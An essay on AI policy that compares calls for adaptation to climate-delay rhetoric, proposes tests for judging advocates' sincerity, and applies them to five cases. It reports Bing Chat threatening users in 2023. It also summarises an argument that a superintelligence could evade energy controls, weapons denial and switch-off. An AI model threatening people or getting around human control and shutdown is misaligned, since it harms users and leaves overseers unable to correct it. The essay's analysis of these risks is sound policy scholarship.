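Calls for more evidence have since become common in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares statements from the debate over SB 1047 with older ones about tobacco and climate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote that current evidence did not justify SB 1047's precautions.

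The similar wording proves little. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody has a comparable finding about AI and mass casualties, so Lofgren's request was more reasonable. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that a lack of evidence is no reason to reject testing and reporting requirements, because those requirements would produce the evidence.

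They also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one bloc, but they found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed their company ties. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research.

### Who pays and who is harmed

Cutting emissions would cost a few large oil companies a lot of money, which gives them a reason to resist. Rules for frontier models would likewise burden a few developers. But an oil company can't sell much oil without adding carbon dioxide to the air, while an AI company may be able to remove a dangerous ability from a model and still sell it.

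Established developers might gain from strict rules. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that licences and costly compliance could shut out smaller rivals. Whether they would depends on how legislators write the rules. SB 1047 and SB 53, for example, applied their main duties only to developers of very expensive models.

Competition also gives a company a reason not to hold back alone, even if it fears its own product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI as moving faster than climate change, with more diverse actors and more immediate competition. A developer that postpones a release may quickly lose customers to a rival, much as a country that cuts emissions alone pays for the cuts while others share the benefit.

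Many of AI's harms fall on outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which led to protests and legal action over pollution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, says that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely.

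An oil executive in Texas can expect to escape much of what warming does to a farmer in Bangladesh, but an AI system capable of the most extreme harms would threaten everyone, including its developers. That gives developers some reason for caution, though a weak one if each expects a rival to build the system anyway.

### How soon the harm comes

The ocean delays warming, so a politician who postpones emissions cuts seldom faces the results. AI can do harm much sooner. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself and compromised 5 to 10% of all computers on the internet within a day. If an AI system did harm that quickly, voters could hold accountable the people who had promised that society would adapt.

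Some technological harms build up slowly. A 1976 article had already warned that most operating systems were hard to secure because they were complex and disorganised. The weaknesses remained after the worm because the internet had come to rely on those systems. Dependence on AI could grow in a similar way, and would then resemble warming more closely.

Delay also affects AI restrictions differently from emissions cuts. A country that starts cutting emissions late still prevents the warming that its further emissions would have caused. But a restriction on an AI capability may stop working once training becomes cheap enough for many people to reproduce that capability. Governments that waited until then could still restrict the next capability, but it would be too late to restrict the earlier one effectively.

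Even a temporary restriction can be useful, contrary to opponents' conclusion that restrictions are futile, because it can give people the time to prepare that Toner wanted. Schelling's case for patience assumed that people would learn faster than the problem developed, and it is weaker when waiting can remove one of the options.

### How far experts agree

People who deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet dispute physics that scientists can demonstrate in a laboratory. Forecasters can project warming from accumulated emissions, though with a wide range. AI has no similar measure. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the term "AI" covers very different systems, so a claim about one may be false of another. Baum notes that forecasts of superintelligence depend on ideas about intelligence, which is much harder to define than heat.

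*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger of AI that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" rather than scientific consensus. It's right about the lack of consensus, but its account doesn't easily fit Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

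*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a major AI research conference learn from how the IPCC builds agreement. A similar process for AI might find agreement on what current models can do but would probably record disagreement about superintelligence.

Governments can still act on a danger that nobody has observed. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a nuclear weapon, since people don't need to see one explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example applies less well to AI, because nobody has a theory of advanced AI as good as physicists' understanding of nuclear explosions.

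The AI debate therefore resembles the climate debate of 1983 more than that of 2012. The 1983 committee advised waiting when scientists still disagreed about how fast the planet would warm, whereas Tillerson argued in 2012, after decades of further research, that people would adapt. Unlike a climate contrarian, someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe is not disputing an established finding.

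### What companies know and say

Some of the best evidence against the oil industry comes from its own files. Bommasani and colleagues report that a 1968 study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 an engineer, John Laurmann, told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. Bommasani and colleagues call the industry's internal evidence "conclusive", which is too strong because scientists still disagreed at the time about how fast warming would come, but the booklet did contradict Laurmann's warning.

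Much of what historians know about this kind of history comes from company records released through lawsuits. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, say that five decades of American litigation have released hundreds of millions of pages. One archive, at the University of California, San Francisco, holds about 150 million pages. Akselrad and Proctor list documents from tobacco, drug, chemical, food, firearms and fossil-fuel companies, but not from AI companies.

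The lack of an AI archive on that list is weak evidence that AI companies have nothing to hide. Cigarette companies began coordinating their response to the science in 1953 but did not reach their main settlement with American states until 1998. The lawsuit and investigations that followed the Hugging Face intrusion might make AI companies' records public sooner. Historians would still need to read them carefully, because Akselrad and Proctor warn that some executives write memos with a future court case in mind.

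AI companies keep a good deal private. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies' internal researchers have no obligation to share what they find. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. This secrecy could hide a contradiction between what companies know and what they say, but it doesn't prove there is one.

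AI developers' public statements could either understate or overstate the danger they privately see. Oil companies publicly played down dangers they knew about. Some AI developers stress the danger in public, so their internal files might show that they thought it smaller than they claimed.

### Harms beyond adaptation

Island states can measure one limit to adaptation by the height of their land. The limits for AI are harder to locate, because they depend on what future systems will be able to do. People who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity often argue that there will be several chances to stop it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

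Swoboda and colleagues list five chances to stop a superintelligence. People could decide not to build it, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. They doubt that any but the first would work, because a superintelligence would by definition be much better than people at planning and persuasion, and so could probably get around the others. Their argument assumes that such a system is possible. If it is, the most reliable way to stop it is not to build it, which is a capability-modifying intervention rather than adaptation.

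### The charge that catastrophe is the tactic

AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe, thinks the usual comparison doesn't describe what AI companies are doing. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that most industries defended dangerous products by sowing doubt, but AI executives exaggerate future dangers to draw attention away from present harms.

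He relies mainly on the order of events. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse. In March 2023, while European politicians negotiated the AI Act and debated problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing new language models. None of the executives who signed the call went on to pause. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

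Luccioni and LaCroix argue that warnings that AI could destroy civilisation work as marketing, because they make the product sound powerful. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's executives emphasised catastrophic risks while deflecting attention from nearer concerns such as lost jobs.

Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably didn't agree on a secret plan, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and pushed it. The order of events also has other explanations. More capable models appeared in 2023, which could have alarmed both executives and politicians. Executives who called for a pause but kept working might have been insincere or feared losing to rivals if they stopped alone. The final AI Act also requires developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many products, to disclose information about their training data and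 safety measures.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in dangerous industries usually minimise risk, and that stressing the danger is a risky way to avoid regulation because it gives governments a reason to regulate. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the surge in AI investment better than talk of extinction does. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if talk of catastrophe distracted from present problems. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, but readers can check these arguments without trusting him.

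Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract the public from its present harms. The sample was 10,800 people, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Participants remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to a University of Zurich news release. This is good evidence against the claim that worry about extinction crowds out other worries. But it doesn't show how legislators divide their time, and neither do the experiments on climate adaptation.

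Warnings of catastrophe can support inaction when the speaker also says that nobody can stop AI. At one of the Senate hearings Leach studied, Sam Altman said his worst fear was that AI developers would "cause significant harm to the world". Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yet according to Leach, neither was willing to consider slowing AI development, because of the belief that it is inevitable. In climate policy, Lamb and colleagues classed the claim that change is impossible as surrender. If nobody can slow AI, people can only adapt to it, however dangerous they think it is.

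Companies can also benefit from the distraction charge. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of many futuristic predictions. He may have been right, but Meta also had a commercial interest in avoiding rules for powerful models.

### What the comparison supports

The comparison is strongest on incentives. A few companies would pay much of the cost of restrictions, while many of the harms would fall on other people, so it makes sense to check who funds an argument for adaptation and who would pay for the protection it promises. AI, like climate change, might also cause harms that no adaptation could address, but this is only a possibility because nobody knows where AI's limits lie.

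The climate comparison gives the least support to accusations of bad faith. Critics of oil companies could cite a growing scientific consensus and the industry's own files. Without similar evidence about AI, a critic can't infer that someone who favours adaptation, or doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, is trying to delay regulation.

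## How to tell sincere adaptation advocacy from strategic delay

Rex Tillerson and Feleti Teo, the prime minister of Tuvalu, both asked for more adaptation. Teo also wanted the world to phase out fossil fuels, while Tillerson rejected the idea that "we just have to stop this". A researcher who counted only their statements about adaptation would put them in the same category.

In *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, a reply to the typology of delay arguments by Lamb and colleagues, Pflieger and De Pryck (2023) argued that the meaning of a statement depends on who makes it and to whom. An oil-producing country may praise new technology as an excuse to keep investing in fossil fuels, while a country that is rebuilding its energy system may praise new technology because it relies on it. Similarly, someone who says that a carbon tax would hurt poor households may want to stop the tax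 or to design it so that it protects those households.

Pflieger and De Pryck also warned that using one label for so many positions narrows debate, because it lets people dismiss as a delayer anyone who calls a climate policy unfair. They noted that many of the typology's examples came from rich countries, and from right-leaning politicians and vested interests, and they doubted that the same arguments recur in every setting. *Climate Obstruction Across the Global South* (2025) gives that doubt some support, because it finds that obstruction takes qualitatively different forms in developing countries and that those countries differ greatly from one another.

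Their criticism is partly unfair, because Lamb and colleagues had accepted that people may use these arguments in good faith. McMahon, in *Scientists Dissect The Tactics Of Climate Delayers*, quotes them saying that policy statements can become discourses of delay if they "purposefully evade responsibility" for cutting emissions. But the typology sorts arguments by their content, so readers can't tell from it whether a particular speaker is evading responsibility on purpose.

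*When Science Becomes Embroiled in Conflict* similarly distinguishes politically motivated denial of science from opposition that comes from "legitimate value judgments and lived experiences". A commuter with no bus service has her own reasons to oppose a fuel tax, even if she uses the same words as an oil company's advertisement.

### Judging intent from conduct

William Lamb, the typology's first author, and Maisa Mattila answered the objection in *Intent in climate delay discourses* (2025). They agreed that context matters and tried to give ordinary readers a way to judge it. They define intent as whether someone is spreading misinformation on purpose, and motive as the person's reason for doing it. They count misleading claims as misinformation, as well as false ones.

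People can judge a speaker's intent from their actions and ties, even though they can't observe the speaker's motive. An executive who tells colleagues that a forecast is sound but tells the public that it is worthless clearly intends to mislead, whether for a bonus or out of loyalty to the firm. Most cases are less clear, so Lamb and Mattila recommend stating a degree of confidence, such as "highly likely" or "unlikely", instead of a verdict.

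Other researchers avoid the question of intent. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) uses "misinformation" for any falsehood about climate change, because intention is "very difficult to assess". This works for a checkable claim, such as Lee Raymond's figure for the human share of carbon dioxide. It is less useful for "we will adapt", which combines a forecast with a judgement about which losses people should accept.

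Lamb and Mattila make the same point about fact-checking. They think examining an argument's logic can help more because it exposes hidden premises, but that it works badly on hedged claims. A critic can attack the conclusion that carbon taxes don't work, but someone who says only that the evidence for them is "limited and uncertain" has not drawn a conclusion to attack.

To learn how other researchers judge intent, Lamb and Mattila screened every article up to March 2024 that cited either the 2020 typology or Coan and colleagues' count of contrarian claims. They kept those that used a stated method to analyse the language of climate policy debates. Few of these discussed intent openly, but most examined the speakers' interests, behaviour or track record. Lamb and Mattila based three questions on those subjects and added three of their own about how and where people argue. The table gives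 all six, with a reason for caution about each.

| Question | What to look for | Why a "yes" can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would climate policy harm the speaker's material interests? | Employment, funding or staff shared with the fossil-fuel industry | Sincere people in the industry have the same interests |
| Does he act against climate policy or against his own words? | Votes, investments, and private statements that differ from public ones | He may object to one badly designed bill |
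| Has he repeatedly made contrarian claims? | Past statements and ties | People change their minds |
| Does he make many claims for delay in quick succession? | A string of weak arguments, too many for an opponent to answer | A policy can have many real faults |
| Does he leave it unclear whether ambitious action is needed? | Repeated attacks on policies, with no alternative | A critic can find a fault without knowing the remedy |
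| Does he speak in a professional setting? | Advertisements and media appearances | Most campaigners for emissions cuts do the same |

Lamb and Mattila call judging intent "a subjective and imprecise exercise" with serious consequences for the people judged. They say one "yes" answer may leave room for doubt, but many should make good faith hard to believe. They also warn against using the label of delay to stifle arguments about who pays for climate policy, since those arguments often express real concerns and can even increase support for the policy.

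The questions are less well tested than they look. The first three reflect what researchers already look at, and many of those researchers chose to study fossil-fuel companies and right-wing groups. The other three come from Lamb and Mattila's own reasoning and experience. They found no study that measured how densely a speaker packs in claims for delay, and only one that traced whether particular people or organisations moved from denying warming to arguing for delay. One of the cases in that study moved the other way.

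Researchers could test the six questions on speakers whose private files later became public. People who hadn't seen the files would answer the questions, and the researchers would check their answers against what the speakers had written in private. Sincere speakers would be harder to find for comparison, because courts mostly order the release of files from organisations accused of wrongdoing.

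### Cheap words and private files

Lamb and Mattila suggest that the strongest evidence of intent might be a speaker's own statement that he means to mislead. In 2021 Keith McCoy, ExxonMobil's senior director of federal relations, came close to making one. Greenpeace UK activists posing as corporate headhunters filmed him saying that supporting a carbon tax "gives us a talking point", HuffPost reported. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, disavowed the remarks and apologised within hours, and that December the company again called for a price on carbon, according to S&P Global (2021).

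Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Support of a Tax on Carbon* says that the company never pushed hard for the tax. Tillerson's 2009 endorsement took up four paragraphs near the end of a seven-page speech, given while Congress was preparing to vote on a rival policy. McCoy made his remark more than four years after Tillerson had left, so it doesn't establish what Tillerson meant, but it does show why a company's stated support for a policy should count for much less than money or lobbying for it.

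Internal documents can also help a company accused of strategic delay. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal ExxonMobil documents from Tillerson's decade in charge. According to WOUB (2023), executives kept privately raising doubts about the dangers of warming and the need to cut back on oil and gas, while the company's scientists were modelling troubling increases in emissions. NHPR's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023) presents these doubts as contradicting the company's public position, because ExxonMobil had already conceded that fossil fuels contribute to warming.

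But Tillerson also expressed doubts in public about how severe warming would be. If executives expressed similar doubts in private, they were probably not hiding a belief that it would be catastrophic, though they may still have been wrong or have believed what suited the company. A reply quoted in Heins's copy of the *Journal* article called the colleagues involved "people of good intent", but a company facing such a report would say that whether or not it was true.

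### Questions about the argument itself

A reader who knows little about the speaker can also test an argument by checking whether it recommends adaptation alongside emissions cuts or instead of them. Titles and slogans often leave this unclear. In 2021 Lomborg published "Climate Change Calls for Adaptation, Not Panic" in the *Wall Street Journal*. A supporter of rapid emissions cuts could agree with that title, since it rejects only panic. GZERO Media's *Fix climate change, don't just adapt to its consequences* responded as though he meant adaptation instead of cuts. An interviewer could find out which a speaker means by asking whether they would still want emissions cuts after the flood walls were built.

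Even a text that clearly supports adaptation in addition to restriction can be easy to misuse. *How to Measure Climate Progress* called Bill Gates's memo less a blueprint than a "Rorschach test", because anyone can quote it selectively. Lamb and Mattila would hold a professional communicator responsible for foreseeing this. That is reasonable up to a point, but no writer can prevent every selective quotation, so the full memo is better evidence of Gates's intent than other people's use of it.

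A second test is whether the speaker can name a level of harm that would justify restriction. Someone who thinks adaptation is cheaper than restriction should be able to describe when it wouldn't be, such as if the sea rose faster than engineers could raise the sea walls. For AI, the threshold might be a model that lets an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If no evidence would change the speaker's mind, their objection to restriction doesn't depend on people's ability to adapt.

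The level also has to be low enough that restriction can still help when the world reaches it. Suppose a city can survive 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, and 20 centimetres more will follow after emissions stop. A government that waits for 60 centimetres before cutting emissions will face 80, so it has to act by 40. A speaker who promises to support cuts "once the harm is clear" may be sincere, but his promise is worth little if the harm becomes clear only after it is too late to prevent more.

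The third test is whether advocates support paying for adaptation, though people can have honest reasons for opposing a particular way of raising the money. They may also support a small measure to avoid a large one. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists "Strategic Concession and Delay" among the tactics that organisations use when people challenge their AI systems. Its example is an organisation that grants exceptions case by case while resisting an audit of the whole system. An organisation that honestly thought the audit poor value would do the same, so it matters whether it has offered another way to find the errors.

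### Why a bad motive doesn't refute an argument

A speaker's sincerity doesn't determine whether his argument is right. If an oil company pays a writer to argue that bed nets save more lives per dollar than emissions cuts, the nets still save as many children as they would if a charity had paid him. Tillerson's remark about moving crops was weak because a subsistence farmer can't follow her crop across a border, and it would have been just as weak coming from a sincere climate scientist.

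Motives and interests matter more when listeners can't check a claim. If a company cites unpublished data to say that a safety rule would cost it $1 billion, listeners have to take its word, and its interest in a high figure is a good reason to ask for the data. Casper and colleagues call hidden industry ties a "red flag" in AI policy, where much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Hiding a tie is worse than having one, because it keeps readers from knowing which claims to check most carefully.

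Intent also helps predict what a speaker will do next. A legislator who sincerely prefers adaptation will probably still vote for the sea wall after the emissions bill has failed, while one who only wanted to defeat the bill has no more reason to support the wall. Supporters of the bill should therefore be slow to trade it for a promise of protection, and should ask for the wall's funding first.

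### A worked example

An advocate counts as strategic if she promotes adaptation in order to prevent emissions cuts and has little interest in seeing adaptation happen. Suppose that half of a group of 200 advocates are strategic and half are sincere, and that a government proposes a levy to pay for adaptation. Suppose also that 80% of the strategic advocates and 30% of the sincere ones oppose the levy. The sincere opponents might think it unfair or badly designed.

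The levy's opponents are therefore 80 strategic advocates and 30 sincere ones. If an advocate opposes the levy, the chance that she is strategic rises from 50% to 80/110, or about 73%. Suppose that 20% of strategic advocates and 50% of sincere ones support a carbon tax, and that these shares are the same among the levy's opponents. Of the 110 opponents, 16 strategic and 15 sincere advocates support the tax. If an advocate opposes the levy but supports the tax, the chance that she is strategic is therefore 16/31, or about 52%, which is almost back to the original 50%.

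The same calculation can be written with odds, the chance that she is strategic divided by the chance that she is sincere. Each sign multiplies the odds by a/b, where a is how often strategic advocates show the sign and b is how often sincere ones do. Here the starting odds are 1, so the final odds are 1 × (80/30) × (20/50) = 16/15. The result depends heavily on the starting odds, as the table shows.

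| Chance of strategic use at the start | After she opposes the levy | After she also supports a carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 73% | 52% |
| 80% | 91% | 81% |

Suppose one reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an advocate is strategic, and another thinks the chance is 80%. They will still disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if both reason perfectly. A critic who concludes that an advocate is "probably" strategic should therefore say how likely she thought it was before seeing the evidence.

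Support for a carbon tax also has to demand enough of advocates to separate the two groups. If it is only a sentence in a speech, strategic advocates may offer it almost as often as sincere ones. If 45% of strategic advocates and 50% of sincere ones do so, hearing it lowers the chance that an advocate is strategic only from 73% to 71%. McCoy's "talking point" remark is a reason to use figures like these for a company that endorses a tax without lobbying for it.

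A material interest that everyone in an industry shares can't distinguish its sincere members from its strategic ones. Every oil executive would lose money from deep emissions cuts, so a and b are both 100%, and the odds don't change. The interest can still matter when comparing executives with outsiders. If 90% of strategic advocates and 45% of sincere ones had ties to the industry, learning that an advocate had such ties would raise the chance that he was strategic from 50% to 67%. But anyone who starts at 67% because a speaker is an oil executive has already counted his interest, and raising the estimate again for that interest would count it twice.

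Counting related signs separately also overstates the chance that an advocate is strategic. Suppose the advocate who opposes the levy also signs a trade group's letter against it. Treating the letter as a separate sign of equal strength would raise the chance that the advocate is strategic from 73% to 88%. But most opponents of the levy would sign such a letter. If 90% of strategic opponents and 80% of sincere ones sign, the chance rises only to 75%.

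This limits what we can learn from counting "yes" answers to Lamb and Mattila's questions. An oil company has an interest to protect, nearly always hires professional communicators, and may well have a record of opposing climate rules. These three answers overlap, so together they are much weaker evidence than three independent answers would be. A count also leaves out evidence of sincerity, because a speaker who pays for both sea walls and emissions cuts gets the same "no" on behaviour as one nobody knows anything about.

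### Five cases

The table applies the six questions and the three tests to five cases. For Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Bernardi and colleagues, "restriction" means rules or limits on AI models instead of emissions cuts. The last row gives the likelihood of strategic use and the confidence in that judgement.

| | Tillerson | Lomborg | Gates | a16z | Bernardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
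| Would restriction harm their interests? | Yes, he ran an oil company | No direct oil influence found | Unlikely, as he backs clean-energy companies | Yes, it invests in AI start-ups | None established |
| Conduct | Spoke for a carbon tax in 2009 but left it out in 2012 | Called for a carbon tax in 2010 but opposed such taxes in 2023 | Pays for clean technology and health | Asks for enforcement money, but its founders fund a campaign against differing state rules | Ask developers to test models and release them in stages |
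| Track record | Accepted warming in 2012, then called its main causes uncertain in 2013 | Accepts warming, has long opposed large cuts | Supports emissions cuts | Opposed SB 1047 | None established |
| Many claims at once? | Yes | Yes, with alternatives | Some, with alternatives | Yes, with alternatives | Few, with alternatives |
| Unclear about the need for restriction? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
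| Professional setting? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Also" or "instead"? | Mostly instead | Instead of large cuts | Also | Mostly instead | Also |
| Harm that would justify restriction | None named | Any harm greater than the cost of preventing it | Supports cuts already | Asks for evidence of added risk but names no level | Support some restriction already |
| Paying for protection | Asked for policy effort but named no sum | Backs spending on health and research | Pays for health and farming programmes | Asks for enforcement money in general terms | No record on budgets |
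| Strategic use | Somewhat more likely than not; low confidence | Less likely than not; low confidence | Unlikely; high confidence | About even; low confidence | Very unlikely; high confidence |

The question about professional setting has the same answer for all five, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Bernardi and colleagues are an easy case because their paper recommends both adaptation and restrictions on AI models, and someone who wanted to prevent restrictions would have little reason to recommend them.

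Gates is nearly as easy to judge. Axios' *Bill Gates urges UN climate summit to refocus on improving lives* (2025) ranks him among the world's top funders of both new climate technology and programmes against disease and poverty. Spending on that scale is much better evidence of sincerity than a sentence in a memo. DeSmog's *Bill Gates Gave $3.5M to Think Tank Run by Climate Crisis Denier* (2025) reports that he also gave money to Lomborg's think tank, and that Alex Epstein, a defender of fossil fuels, celebrated the memo. Epstein's approval shows how an opponent of emissions cuts read the memo, not what Gates intended. But because of the donation, Gates and Lomborg's agreement on priorities shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

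Lomborg is harder to judge. In *On Copenhagen Consensus funding*, Lomborg (2014) wrote that his centre takes no money from the fossil-fuel industry, that donors have no influence over its results, and that some donors wish to stay anonymous. The centre's vice-president gave a similar account, quoted in DeSmog's *Copenhagen Consensus Center*, and said that bloggers' attacks on Lomborg were one reason for the anonymity. That reason is plausible, but the anonymity prevents outsiders from checking the claim about fossil-fuel money.

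Bjørn Lomborg's ideas are hard to explain as simple hostility to government. *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics* (Olsen and Andersen, 2025) contrasts him with the economist Julian Simon, who first inspired him and trusted free markets to solve environmental problems. Lomborg has asked for large public investment in research for many years, which suggests that he is sincere. His position on carbon taxes is less consistent. The Hoover Institution's *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat*, an undated summary of his work, recommends a moderate tax, but he opposed carbon taxes when he spoke to oil executives in Calgary in 2023. If he changed his view to suit his audience, he is harder to trust, though one speech doesn't outweigh two decades of fairly consistent argument.

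Tillerson's interest in selling oil is weak evidence about him in particular, because every oil executive shares it. His silence about the carbon tax in 2012 is stronger evidence. His company's record is weaker evidence than it seems. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, moderator Alan Murray recalls that ExxonMobil ran an aggressive public relations campaign on climate before Tillerson took over, and says Tillerson changed this. Critics shouldn't hold him responsible for Raymond's speeches, or for the oil industry's lawsuit against Vermont, which began years after he left the company.

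a16z has an interest in avoiding rules for models, but so do many investors who may sincerely believe that such rules hurt start-ups. Its proposals on children and on enforcement fit its stated view better than its founders' donations do. Confidence is low because those proposals have so far cost it little. If the firm backed a state law on AI uses that its own companies would have to obey, strategic use would become much less likely. If it worked to remove such laws while offering nothing in their place, strategic use would become much more likely.
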